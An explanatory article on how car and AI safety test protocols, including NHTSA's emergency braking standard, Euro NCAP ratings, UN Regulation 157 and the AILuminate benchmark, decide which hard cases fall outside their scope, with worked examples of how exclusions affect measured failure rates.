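# How safety test protocols decide which hard cases fall outside their scope

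## What does it mean for a case to fall outside a safety test?

A safety test protocol is a document that specifies what testers examine in a product, under which conditions, and how they turn the results into a verdict. Regulators, rating bodies and industry groups write them for cars, medical devices and AI systems. No protocol covers everything that can happen to a product in use. The scope of a test is the set of situations to which its writers intend the result to apply. Many situations outside that scope are hard cases, meaning that they occur in real use and the product is more likely to fail in them than in the standard test. For example, low sun is a hard case for a car that monitors the road with a camera, and a conversation of several hours is one for a chatbot whose makers tested it on single questions.

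An exclusion is any rule or practice that keeps a case from affecting the result. Some exclusions are oversights or are made to save time or money. Others are sound, because nobody learns anything from a test that no laboratory can repeat or a question that has no answer.

### The parts of a protocol

A safety test protocol usually has scenarios, test conditions, measurements, a pass criterion and weights. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, has all of these except weights. It covers automatic emergency braking (AEB), a system that brakes the car by itself when it detects an imminent collision. Most light vehicles built from September 2029 on will have to meet the standard.

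The protocol's scenarios include a stopped vehicle ahead, a slower one, a braking one, a pedestrian, and a steel plate like those that road crews lay over trenches. The car must not brake hard for the plate. For the stopped vehicle, the tester may choose any approach speed from 10 to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. The tests require a dry, even, nearly level surface, an air temperature between 0 and 40 °C, clean sensors, and no rain, fog or smoke. In daylight tests, the car may not travel towards or away from the sun when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and less than 25 degrees to the side of the car's line of travel. The measurements are defined exactly. For instance, braking begins when the car's deceleration reaches 0.15 g. To pass a collision test, the car must not touch the vehicle or mannequin in front of it. The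 car has to pass every test, so a good result in one cannot make up for a failure in another.

The rule also has a general requirement that the brakes work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, but this too applies only under the listed test conditions. The rule therefore sets no braking requirement for rain, either on the track or on the road. It does require a warning lamp when the system detects a malfunction, including weaker performance caused by a blocked sensor.

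Testers use weights when they want a grade instead of a yes or no. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), an independent body, gives new cars up to five stars. According to its *Car safety testing*, around 90 percent of new cars sold have a valid rating. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car collects points in four stages of 100 points each: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The points available in a test are in effect its weight. Within crash protection, frontal impacts carry 40 points, side impacts 35, impacts with pedestrians and cyclists 20, and rear impacts 5. A car needs 80 percent in every stage to get five stars, though two of the stages have lower thresholds while the scheme is new. The weakest stage therefore determines the rating, except that a car can use up to five surplus points from a neighbouring stage.

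AI testers use the same parts under other names. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". That covers the choice of test items, the format of the prompts, and how testers query the model and score its answers. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them. The Network advises evaluators to specify what they cover and acknowledge what they leave out. It also uses the social science term "external validity" for whether results from test conditions carry over to real ones. Excluding cases is harmless to external validity only if the product does about as well in them as in the tested cases, and by definition it does worse in hard cases.

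### Four kinds of test

A product must meet a legal minimum before its maker may sell it. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the minimum standards for cars, including Standard No. 127. The European equivalent is type approval, which even a car with zero stars has passed, as the British motoring organisation RAC points out in *What is Euro NCAP?*.

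Consumer ratings start from the legal requirements. Euro NCAP tests only type-approved cars and describes its own requirements as generally going beyond the legal ones. NHTSA sets legal standards and also rates cars. In its frontal rating test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph. NHTSA gives an occupant position five stars if the dummy's readings imply less than a 10 percent chance of serious injury, and one star if they imply more than 40 percent. The third large rating body is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that three American insurance associations founded in 1959. It has published crash ratings since 1995, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

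Safety ratings have limits that the stars don't show. NHTSA's frontal rating describes a crash between two similar vehicles, and the agency asks buyers to compare only cars within 250 pounds of each other. The rating doesn't cover a head-on crash between a small car and a heavy pickup. A rating's scope also depends on when the car was tested. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that it will revise its protocols every three years, while a rating stays valid for six, so two five-star cars in the same showroom may have been tested under different protocols.

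A product standard is a technical document that a recognised body approves by consensus, for anyone to use repeatedly. Many come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies on them heavily. A device maker that declares its product conforms to a standard the FDA recognises may have less test paperwork to submit. Conformance is voluntary unless a regulation incorporates the standard by reference, according to the FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*. The agency may recognise all of a standard, part of it or none.

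Car testers also borrow from such standards. The dummy cars, pedestrians and cyclists in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) follow an ISO series, and Standard No. 127 incorporates a published method for measuring road friction, which makes that method binding. A law or rating can therefore leave something out because a product standard did, even if the people who wrote the law or rating never discussed the omission.

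An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The main safety example here is AILuminate, developed by the industry consortium MLCommons. It covers 12 types of harm, with 12,000 private prompts per language for the official test and another 12,000 public ones for practice. The grades are mostly relative. A system is graded "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed ceiling of 0.1 percent violating responses. In its draft voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks like this cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

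### Four ways for a case to drop out

A case most simply falls outside a safety test when no one includes it in the tests. For example, a car that never brakes for cyclists can pass Standard No. 127. The definition of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the Code of Federal Regulations mentions "vehicles, objects, and road users", but the collision requirements cover only pedestrians and a lead vehicle facing the same way in the same lane. They therefore also leave out oncoming and crossing cars. Similarly, an early version of the MLCommons benchmark had a taxonomy of 13 hazard categories but tests for only 7 of them. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* warns against using that version to assess the safety of AI systems.

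A test can also include a case but rule out its difficult form through the test conditions. Euro NCAP runs its pedestrian scenarios on a dry track. Makers of pulse oximeters, the fingertip sensors that estimate blood oxygen, check the devices' accuracy on healthy volunteers. AILuminate allows one prompt and one response, which excludes every hazard that needs repeated interaction; MLCommons gives bias as an example. These exclusions are harder for an outsider to notice than a missing scenario, because the results table still has a line for the case, such as "pedestrian".

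Developers of AI tests often discard items after collecting them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is the set of programming problems left after human reviewers removed those they judged flawed or unclear. Discarding items at this stage at least leaves a record, and anyone who keeps the discarded items can score a system with and without them.

Finally, a protocol can test a case under realistic conditions but give it little or no weight in the grade. Rear impact is worth 5 of the 100 crash protection points in the Euro NCAP scheme, so a car could score nothing there and still reach 95. As a partial remedy, the scheme limits a car to four stars, whatever its total, if its neck result in that test is red, the worst band. NHTSA's side crash tests record the force on the dummy's lower spine, but NHTSA does not include that injury in the stars. It reports readings above 82 g separately, some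 of them in a footnote, so a careful reader can still find them, but they affect the grade no more than if they had never been taken.

### Hard cases and invalid ones

A hard case and an invalid one can look alike in the results because the product fails both, but only failure on the hard case is evidence about the product. If a benchmark question has no correct answer, or the answer key is wrong, a model's failure on it isn't evidence about the model. Nor is a car's failure in a braking test evidence about the car if the steering robot strayed from its path. Euro NCAP therefore counts an autonomous emergency braking (AEB) run only if, until the safety system first intervenes, the car stays within 1 km/h of its test speed and, on a straight approach, within 5 centimetres of its path. Without such tolerances, two laboratories could give the same car different scores.

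How hard a case is depends on the situation, not the test, so a case can be hard in practice even when no available test of it is valid. Low sun comes close to this. Because the sun moves and clouds pass, two runs an hour apart are in effect two different tests, yet drivers meet low sun on any clear morning or evening. Leaving it out may well be the right decision about the test, but that doesn't make drivers any safer.

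What falls outside a test depends partly on what testers want to find out. In Euro NCAP's ordinary turning scenarios, a run is invalid if the car strays more than 10 centimetres from its path during the turn. The same protocol includes an extra variation in which a human driver steers instead of the robot. There the tolerance is 40 centimetres, because the system has to cope with natural steering.

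Questions that experts disagree on are harder to handle because some are badly written and others are just difficult. A reviewer who discards every disputed question throws out both kinds.

### What an exclusion can hide

How much an exclusion matters depends on three quantities. Let *c* be the share of real use that lies inside the test, *r_in* the rate at which the product fails there, and *r_out* the rate at which it fails everywhere else. Then

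total failure rate = *c* × *r_in* + (1 − *c*) × *r_out*

Suppose the test covers 90 percent of real use, and the product fails in 1 percent of those cases and 20 percent of the others. Failures in covered cases then make up 0.9 percent of all use, and failures in uncovered cases make up 2 percent. The overall failure rate is 2.9 percent, almost three times the tested rate, and more than two thirds of all failures happen in cases the test doesn't cover. The table shows the effect of various improvements. The figures here and below are invented.

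| Improvement | *r_in* | *r_out* | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Halve failures inside the test | 0.5% | 20% | 2.45% |
| Remove all failures inside the test | 0% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Halve failures outside the test | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |

Eliminating every failure in the tested cases would do slightly less good than halving the failures in the untested tenth of cases, but only the first improvement would raise the score.

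Excluding cases can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival product fails in 1.5 percent of cases inside the test and 10 percent of cases outside it. Its failure rate on the test is 50 percent higher than the first product's, but its overall failure rate is lower, at 2.35 percent compared with 2.9 percent. A buyer who relied on the test would therefore choose the product that fails more often.

The same formula covers cases that are on the list but get little weight in the score. If the hard tenth of real use receives 1 percent of the weight, the scored failure rate is 1.19 percent, still far below 2.9 percent. Invalid items don't represent any real use, so removing them takes nothing away from the total.

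On this account, exclusions are harmless when *r_out* is about equal to *r_in*. With 90 percent coverage, excluded cases produce most of the failures if their failure rate is more than nine times the inside rate. For emergency braking, *c* is most naturally a share of emergencies rather than of kilometres driven, and the choice matters a lot. If wet roads were the only exclusion, and made up 10 percent of driving but 15 percent of emergencies, *c* would be 0.85 and the total failure rate 3.85 percent. The formula also treats all failures as equally bad, though some may be worse than others.

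Of the three quantities, the test measures only *r_in*. Accident records or usage logs can provide an estimate of *c*, but nobody has measured *r_out*. Without it, a tested failure rate of 1 percent at 90 percent coverage is compatible with any total failure rate from 0.9 percent, if the product never fails outside the test, to 10.9 percent, if it always does.

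## Who decides what a test leaves out, and on what grounds?

In car safety, regulators, rating bodies and standards committees choose how much of real use a test covers, and several of them publish their grounds for including or excluding a case. Manufacturers have a say at nearly every stage.

### NHTSA's four conditions

NHTSA considers an update to its star ratings only if there is a significant safety need, vehicle designs exist that meet it, the update could improve safety, and there is an objective test procedure. The agency then publishes a detailed proposal, collects comments, does more research if necessary and announces a decision. If the comments make a new proposal necessary, the agency repeats these steps.

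The questions about need and benefit exclude pointless tests, but the question about existing designs excludes any crash that no car can yet avoid, even one that kills many people. If no car on the market could detect a pedestrian in heavy rain, NHTSA could not rate cars on that ability until some manufacturer had a working design, and manufacturers would have less reason to develop one because no rating would reward it. The requirement for an objective procedure can exclude even a case that some cars handle well. For example, a car that brakes reliably in low sun may get no credit for it.

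A case that meets all four conditions can still wait for years. NHTSA began research on automatic braking for pedestrians in 2011 and discussed adding it to the ratings in 2015. The decision to add it, along with lane keeping assistance and two blind spot systems, came in December 2024 with NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). There was little doubt about the need, since between 2001 and 2021 annual deaths among occupants of passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose from 4,901 to 7,388.

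### Euro NCAP's criteria and working group

In 2026 Euro NCAP added what it calls robustness layers to its crash avoidance tests. These are controlled variations on a standard scenario, such as a slightly different target speed. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, give three criteria for choosing them. A candidate had to be relevant to the causes of real crashes, able to challenge current systems, and feasible to run repeatably in a consumer test. NHTSA and Euro NCAP agree on repeatability, but NHTSA wants proof that some design works, whereas Euro NCAP looks for cases in which present designs struggle. Euro NCAP's approach makes sense for a rating, since a test that every car passes doesn't help anyone choose a car.

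A group of test laboratories, vehicle manufacturers and technical experts took three years to make the choice. They drew on European crash data, academic research, pilot tests, and cases in which laboratories had seen a car behave inconsistently after a minor change to a test. Early trials tested four cars with variations that included a pedestrian in a dark dress, two pedestrians side by side, a speed bump and a row of traffic cones. Some cars that did well in the standard scenario braked much less effectively when there were cones along the road or a parked car nearby. The group left some variations out of the 2026 protocols because they were not feasible, repeatable or relevant enough. It also postponed changes of lighting and scenery in the low-speed tests until 2029, although accident data suggest that these changes matter.

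Manufacturers are useful members of the group because they know how their systems work and can say how long a redesign takes. But they also help decide which weaknesses of their own products will count. One decision about lane departure tests shows how hard it is for an outsider to judge the result. The cars did worst when testers varied where the car would strike an oncoming or overtaking vehicle, because some impact points required the system to recognise that vehicle earlier and from further away. The group limited this variation so that a collision is always less than three seconds away when the car crosses the lane line. Palao and colleagues explain that anything longer would demand unrealistically early detection. They may well be right, but the group also chose to limit the variation that the systems handled worst.

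### What the emergency braking rule leaves out

Ratings are voluntary, so a legal minimum better shows how an agency treats hard cases. US law requires a vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and be objective. In 2021 Congress ordered automatic emergency braking for all passenger vehicles, but the order mentioned only vehicles and objects ahead. NHTSA added pedestrians under its general powers and issued Standard No. 127 in May 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA's explanation published with the standard, answers more than 1,000 comments, many of which asked for additional cases. The table lists the main omissions with the agency's reasons.

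| Case left out | NHTSA's reason |
|---|---|
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | Problems with the test dummies |
| Wheelchair users and other kinds of pedestrian movement | Too little research to set a requirement |
| Pedestrians struck by a turning car | Too little information, and few deaths |
| Pedestrians near the edge of the car's path at night | Not practicable at the speeds that matter |
| A child running out from between parked cars at night | Very rare |
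| Pedestrian tests above 65 km/h | Practicability, safety of test staff, damage to equipment |
| Pedestrians who walk slower than 5 km/h | Easier for the car than faster ones |
| Low-speed vehicles, a US class of small cars for slow roads | None on sale with AEB |

Some of these exclusions probably do little harm. AARP, which represents older Americans, asked whether a walking speed of 5 km/h was low enough to protect people who walk more slowly. NHTSA replied that a slower pedestrian spends longer in the road, which gives the car more time to react. It also tests with a stationary dummy, so slow walkers fall between two tested speeds. The agency tests braking for a vehicle ahead only in daylight, although 43 percent of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened in the dark. It drove six cars at a stopped vehicle in both conditions, a rare measurement of failure rates outside a test's scope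 as well as inside it, and found largely the same results.

Leaving out turning cars excludes many pedestrian crashes but few deaths. According to NHTSA, its pedestrian tests represent 90 percent of fatal pedestrian crashes but only 52 percent of all pedestrian crashes. Turning cars account for most of the difference. They are involved in about 48 percent of all pedestrian crashes, but right turns cause only 1 percent of pedestrian deaths and left turns 4 percent. An agency that wants to prevent deaths can defend the exclusion, though one that gave more weight to injuries might have included turning cars.

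The reason for leaving out cyclists is less convincing. NHTSA's preliminary trials found faults in the design of the bicycle and motorcycle dummies and in how they affected the cars being tested, but Euro NCAP already tests cars against both. Whether an objective test exists therefore depends partly on how much error the testing organization will tolerate. NHTSA has some reason to be stricter, because a bad dummy lowers a car's score in Europe but could lead to a recall in the United States.

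The manufacturer FCA asked NHTSA to include low-speed vehicles in its rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB). The agency answered that it knew of none on sale with AEB, so it could not buy one to test, and without test data it could not show that a requirement was practicable. By that reasoning, a class of vehicle can stay outside the rule as long as nobody installs AEB voluntarily.

Rain is also left out, though NHTSA didn't say so explicitly for the general duty to brake until the final rule. In 2019, 72 percent of fatal rear-end crashes by light vehicles happened in clear weather, 14 percent under cloud and 14 percent in all other conditions. The last figure roughly indicates the share of these crashes left out, though it doesn't count those on roads still wet after rain.

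### Hard cases that stayed in

NHTSA also refused requests to make the tests easier. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, wanted to drop the night-time test with a stationary pedestrian. In its analysis, such cases made up 5 percent of deaths in unlit night-time pedestrian crashes, or 479 deaths between 2014 and 2021. NHTSA kept the test, reasoning that people do stand in dark roads and that the requirement is achievable. All six cars in its 2023 trials passed with high beams, and three passed with low beams.

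The agency was bolder still in keeping a night-time test with a pedestrian walking along the road ahead of the car, which only one of the six cars passed on low beams. But NHTSA left out the night-time test at 25 percent overlap, where the car would hit the pedestrian a quarter of the way across its front. That pedestrian has only just stepped into the car's path, so the system has less time to react than at 50 percent. Safety advocates pointed out that a quarter of the cars in a small NHTSA study could handle this case. The agency replied that they could not do so at the speeds that matter, and that a faster test at 50 percent overlap would save more lives. These decisions show that NHTSA doesn't require a fixed share of current cars to pass a test before calling it "practicable".

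In June 2024 several manufacturers and the Alliance petitioned for the rule to permit contact at up to 10 km/h and to allow several attempts at each test, for example by requiring five passes out of seven. NHTSA (2024) rejected both requests that November. It argued that the law lets it force the development of new technology, even if no single car already meets every requirement. Progress was also fast. In IIHS tests with a stopped vehicle at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided hitting it in every run rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models.

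The manufacturers had a point about consistency. The best car in the agency's 2023 trials, a Toyota Corolla, passed all the pedestrian tests. But when the car ahead braked hard at 80 km/h, the Toyota touched it in three runs out of five. A car has to pass each test at the first attempt, so even the Toyota would have been more likely to fail than pass.

### Where the rule stands at the end of 2026

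On January 17, 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Three days later the new administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. In February the court put the case on hold at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small ones to September 2032. Its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that 2025 models still have trouble consistently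 avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and on the dangers of unnecessary braking, so the requirements themselves may change.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and opposes any weakening of the rule. It adds that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB, a phrase that covers a wide range of systems. Eight days later, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had met a voluntary pledge to fit the technology to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. That pledge, first made in 2016, concerned low-speed systems and doesn't cover crashes above 40 km/h, where, as NHTSA noted in 2024, the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur.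 Nearly every new car can therefore have AEB while many still fail the standard.

### A truck guard test that failed on cost

NHTSA left crashes at 30 percent overlap out of its 2022 rule on trailer rear guards because of cost. Rear guards are steel barriers that stop a car from sliding under the back of a trailer. The rule requires them to be strong enough to protect people in a small car that hits at 35 mph with the full width of its front or half of it. In a crash at 30 percent overlap, the car strikes the guard close to the trailer's corner.

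IIHS had already run the 30 percent test for years and gave an award to trailers that passed. IIHS and safety groups pressed NHTSA to include it, but NHTSA concluded that the benefits would not justify the cost.

Such a calculation is reasonable for any one case, but it can go wrong when repeated over many. Suppose ten kinds of crash each cause 2 percent of deaths, and an agency rejects a test for each because so few people would benefit. Its tests then leave out crashes that cause a fifth of all deaths, even though one improvement, such as a stronger guard or a better sensor, might have helped in several of the ten.

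### How ISO committees decide

ISO committees often set the specifications for test equipment. Each national standards body may join a committee as a participant, with a duty to vote, or as an observer. The participating bodies nominate experts, who draft the standard in a working group. The national bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating bodies that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count.

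ISO aims for consensus rather than unanimity, and defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. The experts may come from industry, government, universities or consumer groups, but ISO doesn't pay them. Manufacturers, suppliers and test laboratories can treat the meetings as part of the job, while a patients' or cyclists' association has to find the money for travel and several years of staff time. Without attending, it can't sustain its opposition. The procedure also makes it tempting to settle a dispute over a difficult case by leaving it for the next edition.

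NHTSA relied largely on ISO standards to specify its dummy cars and pedestrians. When a commenter asked for tighter tolerances on the moving platform that carries the dummy car, NHTSA replied that the relevant ISO document was still a draft and that using it would be premature.

### Do the conditions favour problems that are already solved?

The best argument for strict conditions is that braking systems are inconsistent. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three cars in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car covers 1.7 metres in that time, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. If the sun or the wetness of the road also changed between runs, a manufacturer could face a recall because of the weather on the day of the test, and equally good cars from two manufacturers could get different results.

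However, a fair test doesn't have to suit every design. Honda objected that its current cameras can't reliably recognise pedestrians in the night-time tests. NHTSA answered that other sensors can, and that the agency need not limit a standard to what one manufacturer's equipment can achieve.

The braking rule as a whole could have included more expensive requirements and still been worth its cost. NHTSA expects it to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, for about $354 million. That is at most $680,000 for each life saved or its equivalent in injuries prevented, while the government values a life at $11.6 million. Each additional test, however, would have needed benefits of its own.

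The charge of favouring solved problems fits the condition that a working design must already exist much better than it fits the others. A legal minimum needs some condition like this, because a requirement that no car could meet would stop the sale of new cars. But if every car were rated zero for braking in heavy rain, sales would continue, buyers would get accurate information, and the first manufacturer to solve the problem would have an advantage. Yet the United States applies the stricter condition to its ratings, while the law permits standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology. The delay to Standard No. 127 shows the risk of setting such standards, but a rating could include the same tests without waiting for every manufacturer to be ready.

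The demand for a repeatable test is easier to defend, but it isn't neutral either. Somebody has to pay for a better bicycle dummy or a machine that imitates low sun, so a body that funds test research also influences which cases will later count as testable. The same demand will shape tests of newer technology. NHTSA's future tests for automated driving should be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to a rulemaking notice on the Office of Management and Budget's website, and the AI company OpenAI requires a severe risk to be measurable before tracking it.

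NHTSA accepts that real traffic varies in ways that its standards cannot test efficiently. It allows for this variation when it estimates how many lives a rule will save, but not when it decides whether a car passes. Euro NCAP partly addresses the problem by accepting manufacturers' own road data for conditions that a track cannot reproduce, such as low sun. Those conditions can then count towards a car's score, but the evidence comes from a company that benefits from a high one.

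## Can a formula decide which crashes a car need not avoid?

NHTSA uses four conditions to decide which kinds of crash enter a test. A regulator can also calculate which crashes of a single kind a car must avoid. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane for long periods while the driver stays ready to take over. The system may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The maximum speed was 60 km/h in the original 2021 rule and is now 130 km/h.

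Under the regulation, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Roughly, a crash is foreseeable if its circumstances are common enough for a designer to plan for, and preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it.

Regulators need some limit of this kind because no car can avoid every crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others, which cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Regulators also cannot wait for road data. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, cite an estimate that 100 automated cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show that they are safer than human drivers.

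### A simulated careful driver

An annex to the regulation covers three situations: a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead; a cut-out, where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle; and sudden braking by the car ahead. A simulated driver who can brake but not steer faces each situation. Any crash this driver can't avoid counts as unpreventable.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h. The speed difference is 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. The table shows the simulated driver's steps and how much of the gap each uses.

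| Step | Duration | Gap closes by |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the risk, once the other car is 0.375 m off the centre of its lane | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Build up to full braking of 0.774 g | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Brake fully until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is less than about 10 metres when the other car drifts past the 0.375 metre mark, the crash is unpreventable. For a speed difference of *v* metres per second, the same steps give

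smallest preventable gap = 1.15*v* + (0.6*v* − 0.46) + (*v* − 2.28)² / 15.2

The formula's terms are the distance lost before braking, while braking builds up, and under full braking. It assumes the other car holds its speed and is in the way by the time the gap would close. The regulation's charts come from simulations that also vary how fast the other car moves sideways.

The simulated driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed difference) is below 2 seconds. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, this means a gap below 11.1 metres, so the condition does not affect the result here.

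Almost two thirds of the 10 metres go by before the brakes engage, so the result depends heavily on the assumed delay. Shortening the delay from 0.75 to 0.5 seconds lowers the limit to 8.6 metres, and a delay of 0.25 seconds lowers it to 7.2. With no delay, only the 0.4 seconds for judging the risk remain, and the limit is 5.8 metres. The delay matters more when the speed difference is larger. At 50 km/h, the limit is 32.7 metres, and each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres to the limit instead of 0.6.

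The braking figures assume a road with very good grip. If a wet surface halved the available braking, the limit in the example would rise to about 12 metres, and more crashes would count as unpreventable. A careful human would have slowed down in the rain, and the regulation requires the automated system to do so too, but the simulated driver starts from whatever speed the tester enters.

### The binding rule for cut-ins

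The simulated driver is only guidance. The main text of the regulation has a separate, binding formula for cut-ins, which assumes a machine's reaction time instead of a human's. The system must avoid the crash if

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The 6 m/s² is the assumed deceleration, and the 0.35 seconds cover perception and the build-up of braking. Timing starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. In the example, the system must avoid a crash if the gap at that moment is more than 4.5 metres.

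The rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If it has been visible for exactly that long, the gap was 8.5 metres when the movement began. So the binding rule is slightly stricter than the simulated driver for a quick cut-in. Mattas and colleagues simulated both over a wide range of speeds and distances and found that the two classed similar cases as unpreventable.

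The binding rule also applies only if the other car keeps its speed after it starts to move over. The formula therefore doesn't cover the more dangerous case of a driver who cuts in and then brakes, perhaps because traffic ahead has stopped. The drafters recognised that a system might not fully avoid crashes outside the stated conditions. In those cases they require only that it doesn't switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy.

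### Foreseeable and preventable

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), is a standard for developers that sorts scenarios into four classes by the same two properties. The table shows what Regulation No. 157 requires in each class.

| | A careful driver could prevent the crash | A careful driver could not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable | The system must not cause the crash | The system must act to minimise the risk |
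| Not reasonably foreseeable | No specific test, but the system must avoid the crash if it safely can | No specific test, only a general duty to be free of unreasonable risk |

ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways and does not address misuse, cybersecurity or the interface between the car and its driver. It therefore does not cover a crash that happens because the driver misread the display and didn't take over.

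The regulation has a formula for "preventable" but no number for "reasonably foreseeable". That need not be a defect in law. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the meaning of careful driving follows social norms that courts gradually clarify by ruling on past accidents. But an engineer has to know which situations to design for before an accident happens, and an approval authority may disagree about which those are.

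One way to get a number is to set a limit on how often a car may meet something outside the planned range. That is the method of de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They choose the range so that

encounters per hour × share of encounters outside the range = threshold per hour

They applied this to 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers, who met 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. With a threshold of 0.1 per hour, the range has to include 97.9 percent of cut-ins. One such range covers gaps down to 3.14 metres and cutting-in cars travelling at least 70 percent as fast as the automated car. With a threshold of 0.01 per hour, the limits fall to 0.9 metres and 10 percent. The other car in the example above travels at 67 percent of the automated car's speed, so its cut-in is unforeseeable under the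 first threshold but foreseeable under the second.

Neither threshold excludes only freak events. A threshold of 0.1 per hour excludes events that happen to a driver once in ten hours. Even at 0.01 per hour, 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would together meet 1,000 "unforeseeable" cut-ins every day. Much lower thresholds would need far more data. An event that occurs once in 100 hours would be expected less than once in 63 hours of data, so the wider range already depends on a curve fitted to milder cut-ins. The equation also has many solutions, so a designer could accept a narrower range of speeds in exchange for a wider range of gaps, and the threshold wouldn't show which choice was safer.

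An earlier Japanese method takes the range that covers a fixed share of each type of scenario, such as 99 percent. This is less strict than it sounds, because with 4.7 cut-ins an hour, one of the remaining 1 percent occurs about every 21 hours.

### Human limits and machine limits

One objection to the simulated driver is that a computer doesn't need 0.75 seconds to move a foot to the brake. In the example, a machine that started to react at the same moment as the simulated human, but with the reaction time and braking from the binding formula, would need a gap of only 4.5 metres. All crashes at gaps between 4.5 and 10 metres would then count as unpreventable under the human standard, even though the machine could avoid them.

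The drafters noted in the annex that the system may be able to prevent some of the "unpreventable" crashes, and the regulation requires it to avoid any collision that it can avoid safely without causing another. Formally, then, the formula doesn't excuse a system that could have done better. But this general duty is harder to enforce, because an authority must show that a particular system could have avoided a particular crash, whereas it can check a car against a simulated driver in thousands of cases.

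A human standard still has advantages. Regulators can explain it to the public, and manufacturers know in advance what they have to achieve. It is also more demanding than it sounds, because the simulated driver, unlike many real ones, is never tired, distracted or drunk.

Human reaction times vary, so even "what a careful driver could do" doesn't set a single threshold. De Gelder and Op den Camp give their simulated driver a random reaction time with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28. They repeat each scenario and count how often the driver crashes, and their case study uses 50 percent as the threshold. In the 20 km/h example, changing the reaction time by one standard deviation shifts the smallest gap at which the driver can avoid a crash by about 1.6 metres. A 50 percent threshold would also excuse a car for a crash that four in ten attentive drivers would have avoided.

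### Drivers who slow down early

The simulated driver also falls short of real ones because it does nothing until there is an emergency and then brakes as hard as it can. Real drivers often see a cut-in coming and ease off. Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre show three examples from drone recordings of German motorways. In each, the driver behind began to slow down a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking.

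The researchers compared the regulation's careful driver and its binding formula with two models that anticipate danger. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by the driving technology company Mobileye and its then owner Intel, is a set of rules for keeping safe distances. A car must brake firmly if it loses both its safe distance ahead and its safe distance to the side. The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which the researchers designed, can also brake gently. It first checks whether the other car is moving towards the automated car's path and would get there before the automated car had passed. If so, it brakes in proportion to how far the gap has shrunk below a safe distance.

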